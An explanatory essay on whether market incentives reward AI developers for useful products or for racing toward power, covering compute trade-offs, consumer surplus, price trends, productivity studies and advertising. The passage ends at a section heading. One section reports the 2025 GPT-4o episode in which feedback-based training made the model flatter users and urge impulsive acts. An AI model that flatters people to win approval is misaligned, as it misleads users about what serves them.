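# Do market pressures reward AI developers for useful products or for winning a race for power?

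## Usefulness, profit, competition and power

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them, mostly through monthly subscriptions and usage fees. They also spend heavily to build stronger models before their rivals do. People who follow the industry disagree about why. Some think the companies chase better models because customers pay for them. Others think customers mainly fund a race whose prize is larger than anything the companies could earn from subscriptions. The answer affects how far the public can rely on market pressure to steer what these companies build.

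### One data centre, two uses

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds models at or near the highest capability yet reached, faces a practical version of this question whenever it opens a new data centre. It can use each chip either to serve paying customers (customer compute) or to develop the next model (research compute), but not both at once.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used invented round numbers to describe the trade-off between research and revenue to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half to train models. Serving customers brings in $150 billion and training brings in nothing yet, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. A company that only trained models would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or buy the next year's compute. One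 that only served customers would fall behind and lose them. Amodei expects diminishing returns to limit research between those extremes. Another $20 billion would make the training budget 1.4 times as large, but each of those dollars would improve the model less than the earlier ones did.

Customers and research need each other, but that does not show which a company would favour if it had to choose. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Patel (no relation) in August 2026 that developers usually use about 60% of their compute for training and 40% for customers (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). He expects the customers' share to shrink. His host calculated that if a developer has 20 gigawatts of capacity and each gigawatt could earn $100 billion from customers, moving a tenth of the total to research means giving up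 $200 billion of revenue. Research took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

This matters mainly because compute is scarce. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that a developer that runs short has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. But not every developer is short of compute. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describe startups that seem to have committed to too much, so renting to others is a third possible use for a data centre. Buying too much is also dangerous. Fortune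 (2026) reported that Amodei thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin his company.

### Why a seller serves strangers

The classic reason to expect a company to look after its customers comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker* counts the passage among his best known. In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, in the AdamSmithWorks edition, Smith argues that a person in a commercial society needs the help of great multitudes, but a whole life is scarcely long enough to win the friendship of a few. People therefore cannot rely on kindness for most of what they need. Instead, they get help by showing others that they will benefit from giving it, as every offer of a bargain does. Smith writes that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the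 brewer and the baker because of "their regard to their own interest".

The argument also applies to AI. A developer's staff may never think about a particular accountant, but they have a reason to build a model that handles her spreadsheets well, because she will pay for one.

Wight's *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand* shows that Smith's phrase "invisible hand" comes from a discussion of merchants who keep their capital at home for their own security and, without intending to, bring investment to their country. Smith wrote that the hand works this way "in many other cases", but people often stretch his point into a claim that self-interest always serves the public.

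Smith's argument also applies only to people who have something to offer in return, as he recognised when he described a beggar who lives on charity. So we need to distinguish usefulness from public need. Usefulness is the benefit a product brings its users by their own informed judgement, which can differ a good deal from how much they use it. Public need is what would benefit people generally, including those who cannot pay and those affected by products they never buy. Smith gives a reason to expect sellers to offer useful products, but much less reason to expect them to meet public need.

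### A $20 subscription

Suppose an AI subscription is worth $60 a month to its user, meaning she would pay at most that much if she understood well what it did for her. It costs the seller $12 to supply, and the price is $20. The user gains $40, the difference between the most she would pay and what she does pay, which economists call consumer surplus. The seller gains $8 in profit. Together they gain $48, the difference between what the subscription is worth to the user and what it costs to supply, and the price only divides that sum between them.

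The $12 covers running the model but not developing it, so a company can profit on every sale and still lose money. In another of Amodei's invented examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and it brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. But the company is also spending $10 billion to train the next model, so it makes a loss overall.

Now a rival offers an equally good subscription for $15, and the original seller has to match it. The user's gain rises to $45 and the seller's profit falls to $3. The total is still $48, because the price cut only moves $5 from the seller to the user. But a lower price also brings in new buyers. Someone who values the subscription at $16 would buy it at $15 but not at $20, and that sale creates $4 of new value.

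If more such rivals arrive, the price falls towards $12. Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above that competitive level without losing most of its customers. A sole seller that knew exactly what the subscription was worth to this user could charge almost $60 and keep nearly all of the $48.

Suppose instead that the seller improves its product, so that a subscription is worth $70 to the user and still costs $12 to supply, while rivals sell a version worth $60 at its cost of $12. A rival's offer leaves the user $48 ahead, so the better seller can charge up to $22 before she switches. At that price it makes a $10 profit, which equals the extra value of its product to her. When the rivals catch up, that $10 goes to users. Dwarkesh Patel raised this as an objection to Amodei, arguing that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so it earns money only while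 it has a frontier model. Amodei did not accept that this requires endless progress, because a few firms selling somewhat different models can all keep a margin.

The example implies that racing does not prove a company has stopped caring about customers. Even a seller that thought only about its customers would race, because it would earn more by being ahead and less once others caught up.

So far the sale has affected only the buyer and the seller. Suppose that each subscription also does $50 of harm to somebody else, for instance because some users commit fraud with it. This harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale and so is not reflected in the price. The user still gains $40 and the seller still gains $8, so the sale goes ahead, but the total is now a loss of $2. A rival that cuts the price to $15 does not reduce this loss. If the law made the seller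 pay for the harm, supplying the subscription would cost $62, more than it is worth to the user, and the sale would not happen.

Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose a precaution costing $5 per subscription would prevent the harm entirely. The total gain would be $43, compared with a loss of $2 without it. But the careful seller now has costs of $17 and cannot match a careless rival's $15 price, and customers have no reason to pay the difference because they do not bear the harm. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, describes the same problem with noisy bakeries, where each buyer picks the cheaper loaf even though everyone might prefer a quieter market. Neighbours can bargain with one noisy bakery, and governments have cleaned up city air, but harms that are global, delayed and disputed are much harder to address. The essay includes the risk of catastrophe from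 advanced AI among these, and adds that any firm that slows down risks being overtaken. Its conclusion is meant for readers who already think that risk is large, but the mechanism does not depend on that belief and applies equally to fraud.

Some harms fall on the buyer, and the market handles those better. A bank that fears leaks of its own data will pay for a model that prevents them. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, expects businesses and governments to be the more cautious buyers. It sees more risk in consumer markets, where buyers often know less than sellers and some of the risk falls on others. It also counts a company's internal use of its models as a market, but Smith's argument fits that market badly because there is no outside buyer to please.

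A seller may also have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned sale of shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Such a duty would matter most in cases like the $5 precaution, where self-interest favors the wrong choice.

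### Competition within a market and competition for it

The rival with the $15 subscription competes within a market, where both sellers expect to keep sharing the customers and the threat of losing some of them holds prices down. Competition for the market is rivalry to become the dominant supplier. Selling the subscription at $10 loses $2 a month on each customer, which is a poor plan for a company that expects to share the market indefinitely. But the loss may be worthwhile if the company expects its rivals to give up, because it can then charge $40. Low AI prices today could therefore come from healthy competition or from an attempt to eliminate competitors.

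Amodei expects several firms to keep sharing the market. In his view, monopolies like Facebook arise from network effects, where each new user makes a service more valuable to the others, while AI looks more like cloud computing, where the cost of entry leaves three or perhaps four firms. He invoked the Cournot equilibrium, a standard model in which a few independent firms each decide how much to supply and the price settles above cost but below what a monopolist would charge. On this view, a new entrant with $100 billion would mostly lower everyone's margins, including its own. As the head of a leading developer, Amodei has obvious reasons to say that his industry will not become a monopoly, and he joked that his lawyers dislike the word. CNAS treats the future structure of the market as an open question and takes the possibility of monopoly seriously.

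In *The moat is moot*, the commentator Nicolas (2026) concedes that competition drives down the price of any given level of AI capability, but argues that staying ahead matters more than being able to defend a position. If that is right, the leader has to win its place again with each new model, and being first this year does not amount to dominance.

### Three things called power

In arguments about an AI "race for power", "power" has at least three meanings. The first is market power, or power over prices, as in the subscription example. The second is a technical lead, which means having a better model than anyone else. The third is political or coercive power, the ability to shape what governments do or to force people to act against their will.

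Usefulness, profit, competition and power do not guarantee one another. The only cinema in a town has power over prices but not over the police. A developer with the best model in the world can still have little power over prices if most buyers find a cheaper model good enough. A developer can also have a lead that it does not sell. Dylan Patel suggested that, if progress speeds up sharply, a developer might keep its best model six months ahead of anything the public can use.

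The strongest warnings are about coercive power. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said in *The race no one can win*, an episode of the podcast Masters of Scale, that the winner could out-hack its enemies, perhaps shut down their AI systems, and dominate weapons development. Subscription revenue would not measure that kind of power. Political power can grow less visibly. CNAS worries that a provider might become too big to fail, which would make it harder for the government to protect national security. A technical lead does not by itself give a company either kind of power, so anyone arguing that a company is racing for power has to explain how the lead would produce it.

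### Two claims to test

One claim is that AI companies earn more mainly by making products that are more useful to the people who buy them, and that they race each other to do so. The opposing claim is that the race now lets a company gain more without benefiting the public more.

Tristan Harris, Raskin's co-founder, gave a blunt version of the decoupling claim to GZERO Media. He said profit is "only a piece of the story" and the real incentive is to be first to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. His host, Ian Bremmer, objected that this was a very long-term aim for a company, and Harris agreed. But Harris also counts trillions of dollars as part of the prize, so part of the incentive he describes is profit that arrives late. If the winner had to earn those trillions by selling people things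 they want, the race would still reward usefulness. It would do so much less if the winner could use its lead to take what it wanted or shut out everyone else. This question bears on Anthropic's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that the core of the plan is AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

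The claims imply different prices. If profit follows usefulness, competition should push the price of any given capability towards its cost, and a company should be able to charge extra only for a model that does more for its buyers. If the race has separated profit from usefulness, prices should depend on what helps a developer win. A developer might sell below cost for years to keep customers away from rivals, or turn away profitable customers to free machines for training.

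Both claims allow for enormous research spending, so its size proves little. The better test is how that spending responds to customer demand. A company that depends on being useful should stop adding research compute once the next dollar would earn more from serving customers now than from a better product later, and it should cut back when demand disappoints. A company in a race decoupled from usefulness should keep raising the share of compute it gives to research, even as each machine that serves customers becomes more profitable. Dylan Patel expects this pattern, but his reason is that building AGI is "way more profitable", so even a rising share would leave open where the later profit comes from. Formal economic models treat such races as contests, in which the reward depends on being ahead of rivals and not on the absolute value of what anyone produces.

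Release timing is the weakest of these tests. A company that depends on sales should release a model once it works reliably enough and people would pay for it, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. A company racing for power might keep its strongest model in-house to speed up its own research, or rush a model out to show that it leads. Because racing could explain both early and late releases, showing that a company is racing requires evidence of its reasons for the timing. Safety concerns or pressure from regulators can also delay a release.

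Market pressures can reward a company both for useful products and for winning a race for power, even in the same year. Dylan Patel says that most of the value these models create has so far gone to users. His example is the trading firm Jane Street (a sponsor of the podcast), which he says makes far more from the models it pays for than Anthropic makes in profit. He also says that the only reason to have so much compute for serving customers is to enlarge the training fleet. These claims are consistent, because a company can serve its customers well for its own ends, just as Adam Smith's baker need not care about anyone's dinner. But the baker has to keep baking good bread to earn more, while a developer whose models began to do most of its research might not depend on its customers in the same way. Profit could therefore follow usefulness for years and then stop.

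## What buyers gain from AI products, and when profit follows that gain

AI customers have benefited from competition so far, which is the best argument for trusting it. RealClearMarkets' *It's Good That Competition In the AI Space Is Brutal* argues that the leading edge of AI has become fiercely competitive while many other industries have consolidated, and that customers have gained fast innovation, lower costs and more choice. Some economists add that customers appear to keep most of the value these products create, so even a company that only wanted to get rich would give most of it away.

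Whether profit also follows public need depends on four conditions. Buyers must be able to judge quality, or a seller can earn more by seeming helpful than by helping. They must also bear the effects of using the product, or it can sell well while doing more harm than good, like the subscription in the earlier example that does $50 of harm to somebody else. People who need the product must be able to pay for it. New rivals must be able to enter the market; otherwise, a seller can raise its price or stop improving the product. No real market meets all four conditions perfectly. AI services come closest to meeting the last, at least below the frontier, and the evidence is mostly in their prices.

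### The falling price of a fixed capability

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of reaching a given score on standard tests changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. The researchers multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time, then compared models with similar scores. The price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. At that rate, a job that costs $100 now would cost $10 to $20 in a year. A smaller sample suggests that prices also fell for software engineering.

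*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites much higher estimates, with prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues think their figure is lower partly because they priced whole tests rather than single tokens. Newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the price of an answer does not always fall when the price of a token does. The lower figure is probably closer to what a customer would see on a bill.

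Either better technology or thinner margins could explain the fall in prices. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help separate the two. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that closed models' prices fell only slightly faster than open ones'. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the open-weight trend, they attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, a larger effect than either hardware or competition. One such improvement is the "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of a model for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which cuts computation about 18-fold.

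Rivalry therefore seems to have stopped sellers from keeping the savings, though it did not create most of them. A monopolist whose costs fell that fast would normally pass on only part of the reduction. Buyers also have many models to choose from. The same study of prices covers 318 models on sale through the marketplace OpenRouter on one day in March 2026, though that count overstates the number of rivals because one developer can list many models.

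The best models are not getting cheaper, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Customers content with last year's capability pay a fraction of last year's price, while those who always need the best pay more. New developers can also enter the market more easily at last year's level of capability. At the frontier, how close rivals are in capability matters more than how many there are.

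### What people would want for giving it up

The price of a product doesn't measure how much customers gain from it. To estimate that gain, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. The survey offered each person one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access. Subscribers who give up access also stop paying for it, so their answers already account for the subscription price (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*).

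The average consumer surplus was $124.50 a month per adult user. Across 115 million adult users in the United States, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

The median was only about $11, so half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for less than the price of a typical subscription, while 12% refused even $500. If every user valued access at the median, the total would be about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the published $172 billion. The published figure therefore depends heavily on the users who reported the highest values. Their gains belong in the total, but their answers are the hardest to check. The estimate could also be too low, because it counts everyone who refused $500 as valuing access at exactly that amount.

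I would expect the opposite error from the way the question works.

The offers were hypothetical, and people usually ask for more to give up something they have than they would have paid to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the selling price as the right measure for something people already own, but an estimate based on what people would pay would probably be lower.

The question also covered every AI tool at once. Valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value access more. The tools may therefore be close substitutes for the average user. If so, losing one would matter far less to that user than losing them all. A single developer can't take credit for much of the $172 billion, because most of its users could switch to another tool.

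The total has kept growing. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of the same researchers of $97 billion for 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. But the latest growth came from new users, and the value per user fell between March and July 2026. The drop was small and four months is a short time, but it does not fit the idea that each better model raises the value ordinary users get.

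### How much of the value innovators keep

Innovators have usually kept very little of the social value they created. The economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated their share at about 2.2%. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite him for "around 3%".) In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of producing something. The innovator can at first charge more than the new cost and keep the difference, but imitators gradually reduce it. Using data on productivity and profits in American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001, he estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year. So if an invention saves $100 a year, its inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while the public keeps the rest.

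The AI figures look similar, but they count sellers' revenue, whereas Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their US surplus with about $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, which would give sellers less than 8% of the combined total. The revenue figure leaves out what businesses pay, and it comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025, eight months before the survey.

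A better reason to expect Nordhaus's result to hold for AI is that developers copy one another quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are a few months to a year behind the frontier, and a developer with so short a lead could lose its profit margin even faster than the innovators Nordhaus studied. The main reason for doubt is that his figure averages half a century of innovations in an economy where imitation mostly worked. If a leading model sped up its owner's research enough to stay ahead of imitators, the owner could keep a much larger share of the gains.

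When a company keeps only a small share of the value it creates, customers benefit but the company has a weak incentive to innovate. If it expects to keep 2.2%, it will turn down a project that costs $5 million and would bring the public $100 million, because its share is only $2.2 million. Uneven shares can also lead a company to choose the less valuable project. If it can keep a tenth of the value of a coding assistant and almost none of the value of better health advice for people who don't pay, the coding assistant will be more profitable even when the advice is worth more. A company that kept the same share of every project, however small, would still rank them correctly.

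### Time saved and time lost

Users can value a product highly and still misjudge what it does for them. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the programmers had expected AI to make them faster. If experts can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, less experienced buyers may find it hard to tell what a subscription does for them.

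That result is out of date as a measure of the tools themselves. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Turning down paid work to keep using a tool is strong evidence of demand for it, but the first trial is a reason not to treat that demand as proof of a speedup.

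Results in other jobs depend heavily on who uses the tool. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), who all work for Figma, tested Figma Make, the company's product for building designs from written instructions. They recruited 50 designers and 50 product managers, gave half of each group the tool, and asked everyone to make the same three changes to a social media app. Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Product managers saved the most time, while designers showed no significant saving overall and gained only on the most complex task. Counting only people who finished weakens the comparison, because the tool may have affected who finished.

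People with less experience or education gained more in several other trials. Stewart and colleagues describe one in which AI helped workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with most of the gain among newer and lower-skilled staff. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. AI improved everyone's performance, and people with less education improved most. Education still affected how well they did on a later task without AI.

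Newer models can also help substantially more than older ones. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is direct evidence that the race for better models can benefit buyers. But AI developers also need this kind of work done, so a model that is good at it would be worth building even if no customer bought it.

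In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) tried to measure gains in value rather than speed, because the two can differ when AI changes which tasks people work on. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would have taken her much longer by hand. If she wouldn't have built it without AI, the time saved overstates her gain.

Scientists report that AI saves them a lot of time but also brings new delays. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data on how people use Google's Gemini models. Scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and put most of that time back into research. That average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).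 Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46% of scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs, and that 41% of those surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Even if the seven-hour figure is accurate, patients benefit from a new drug only after it has been tested.

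A small share of workers gets most of the benefit from AI. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. More than half of the workers did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rose with education and income. This seems to conflict with the trials in which less educated people gained most, but those trials gave AI to people who might not otherwise have used it.

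Employers often pay for AI tools that their workers use, and the two may not share the gain. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that AI cut Korean workers' working time by 3.8%, but that workers mostly took the savings as leisure on the job and did not produce more. This left them better off but gave their employers little reason to pay more for the software. *The real ROI of AI for knowledge work (what reaches the paycheck)* (Sumi, 2026) describes a Danish study of 25,000 workers that found savings of 2.8% of hours and no significant effect on earnings. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Imas had at first seen no AI effect in national figures but thought by March 2026 that one was appearing.

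### Demand is not need

Even a buyer who judges a product perfectly has little reason to consider its effects on others. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* lists costs that AI companies and their customers can leave to other people, including energy costs, environmental damage and lost revenue for publishers. It also imagines an AI assistant for doctors. A practice's managers could use it to give each doctor more time with patients, or to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. The patients and dismissed doctors would bear the effects of software that the managers chose.

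Profit can also fail to follow benefit when the people who would gain most can't pay much, and medicines are the clearest example. Suppose one drug would save the lives of 100,000 people who can each pay $5, and another would treat baldness in 100,000 people who can each pay $500. Each costs $10 million to develop and almost nothing to make. The first would bring in $500,000 and the second $50 million, so a company seeking profit will develop the baldness treatment. More competition would make that treatment cheaper but would not help the dying patients.

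Defenders of the market can reply that a model built for lawyers can also answer a poor farmer's questions at little extra cost, whereas a baldness drug does nothing for a fatal disease. About three quarters of the users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had no paid subscription. The typical user valued access at about $11 a month, so many of those without a subscription would get nothing if everyone had to pay $20. People who cannot afford the best model can often use something similar within a year or so, once the price has fallen or an open-weight model has matched it.

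This reply is good on access but weaker on what companies choose to build. Paying customers still shape the product, and other people benefit only when it happens to suit them too. Companies may give little attention to a language whose speakers are mostly poor, even if many of them use the free version. They can also withdraw free access when it stops serving their plans. Cheap access doesn't help people who are harmed by AI but don't use it. Public funding can fill some of these gaps. Schneier on Security gives the example of Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data using renewable hydropower. Its developers do not need to make a profit.

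### What subsidised prices do to revenue

Revenue is a poor measure of usefulness when sellers charge less than their costs, even though people seldom pay for things they don't want. Suppose a heavy user values a subscription at $25 a month, pays $20 and costs the seller $35 to serve. She gains $5 and the seller loses $15, so together they are $10 worse off, but the seller records $20 of revenue. Giving free access to a light user who values it at $11 and costs $2 to serve creates $9 of net value but no revenue. A company could therefore double its revenue by signing up heavy users at a loss, and revenue might make a company with many satisfied free users look less useful than it is.

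Subsidies affect the survey estimates too. The heavy user's $5 counts towards consumer surplus even though investors paid for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not subtract sellers' losses, so part of the $172 billion may be a transfer from shareholders to users. They say that theirs is not a full analysis of welfare.

Subsidies probably do not explain most of the fall in the price of a fixed AI capability. Prices for open-weight models have fallen almost as fast as prices for closed ones, and a company that hosts someone else's model has little to gain from selling at a loss for long, because its customers can move to another host of the same model. But hosts do not pay to train the models, so their prices do not show whether customers would cover the cost of developing them. A clearer test would be whether customers stayed if developers raised prices enough to cover both developing and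 running the models. If most did, revenue would be good evidence that the products were worth their full cost to buyers. If most left, much of the earlier revenue would have depended on the discount.

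## When AI companies earn more from attention or reputation than from usefulness

Even a company that wants only to serve its customers well can't observe usefulness directly. It may take a year to learn whether a chatbot gave good advice about a business loan. In the meantime, the company can count how long people spend with its product, ask whether they liked an answer, and check how its models score on public tests. These figures usually rise when a product improves, but they can rise when it doesn't. Once revenue or investment depends on one of them, competition pushes companies to raise it in whatever way is cheapest. This can happen in an ordinary market, without any race for power.

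### Approval in the moment

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. It praised them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in some detail how this happened. ("Sycophancy" is the field's word for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

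In one of the later stages of training, a model writes responses to a prompt, the developer uses reward signals to rate them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the highly rated kind. OpenAI combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

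A developer can end up rewarding flattery without meaning to by giving more weight to approval. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small number of people try the new version and the company compares their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage patterns. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk before, but the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI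 launched the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the judgment of hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

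OpenAI's mistake was to trust its customers' ratings too much, and it was hardly trying to exploit anyone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who asks whether to leave her job and sell candles may enjoy hearing yes, and press thumbs-up before she can judge how useful the advice is. If she loses her savings a year later, her rating doesn't record that.

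The quick withdrawal suggests that the market has some defences. Users noticed the problem, several journalists told Willison that they were looking into the story, and OpenAI acted within days. But people could easily spot this flattery. A model that agreed with its users only slightly too often might win the same approval without provoking complaints, and a company that refused to build such a model could lose users to a rival that did.

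### Time spent

Advertising can make longer conversations more profitable. Suppose it costs half a cent to answer a message, and an ad below the answer earns one cent. A user who finds what she needs in two messages brings in a cent of profit, while one who needs six messages brings in three cents. If she paid a flat monthly fee instead, the four extra messages would cost the company two cents and bring in no revenue.

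OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), ads appear on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on more expensive subscriptions. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion by the end of August. In early December the company's finance chief put it at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). The latest figure follows a spike on Cyber Monday, so a full year at that pace is far from certain.

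Even at $3 billion, the ads earn little per person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so the ads earn about $2.50 per user a year, or what a Go subscriber pays in ten days. That leaves a lot of room for growth, some of which could come from showing each person more ads. OpenAI lets advertisers pay for views, which makes long conversations more valuable, or for clicks, which rewards conversations that end near a purchase.

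OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels them and keeps them separate, and that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". For its first tests, it planned not to show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. When the tests began, OpenAI said that free users could also turn ads off if they accepted a smaller daily allowance. A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought that OpenAI would find the promise about time spent harder to keep than its promises about ads and personal data.

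The promise is harder to check than an ad label, because outsiders can't see what a company rewards in training. A company could also break the promise without meaning to. In its 2025 A/B tests, OpenAI looked at usage patterns among other measures, and a company that regularly picks the version people use more may end up with longer conversations even if nobody set that as a goal.

Older platforms give reason to worry. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024) describes research on Amazon's product search, where people tend to click on whatever is at the top, even when it is a paid placement. The most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the best ordinary results and 33% lower in Amazon's own ranking. Amazon disputes this, saying that the research overstates limited data and that Amazon clearly marks its ads. But labels may not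 help much if people have learned to trust the top of the page. OpenAI planned to put its first ads at the bottom of answers, which should weaken the effect while they stay there.

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or character, depend on attention even more, because the conversation is the product. A user who spends two hours a day with a companion may be enjoying herself, or she may be lonely and unable to stop, and the company can't tell which from the time alone. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, about 3% of its earlier billion-dollar valuation, though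 a court still had to approve the sale.

So a company can hold people's attention and still fail to make money from it. Character.AI's bankruptcy is not clear evidence that the market punished it for harming its users, since a bankruptcy can have many causes and families brought the lawsuits. The sale also shows that the user data a company gathers while it holds people's attention can be valuable. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that state attorneys general objected to selling people's conversations. The company has since said that it will transfer user data to the buyer, except for the data of users under 18, so the data of adults who confided in its characters would go to an owner they did not choose.

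The best reply to these concerns is that most AI companies still want people to pay. OpenAI describes ads as one part of its business, alongside subscriptions, sales to companies and usage fees. Subscribers can leave every month, and their extra messages add to the seller's costs but not its revenue, so the seller does best when they get results quickly and renew. This incentive works well when customers can see the results, such as whether a program runs. It works less well for companionship, where people may renew because they are attached to a character, even one that is bad for them.

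### Willing use and a collective loss

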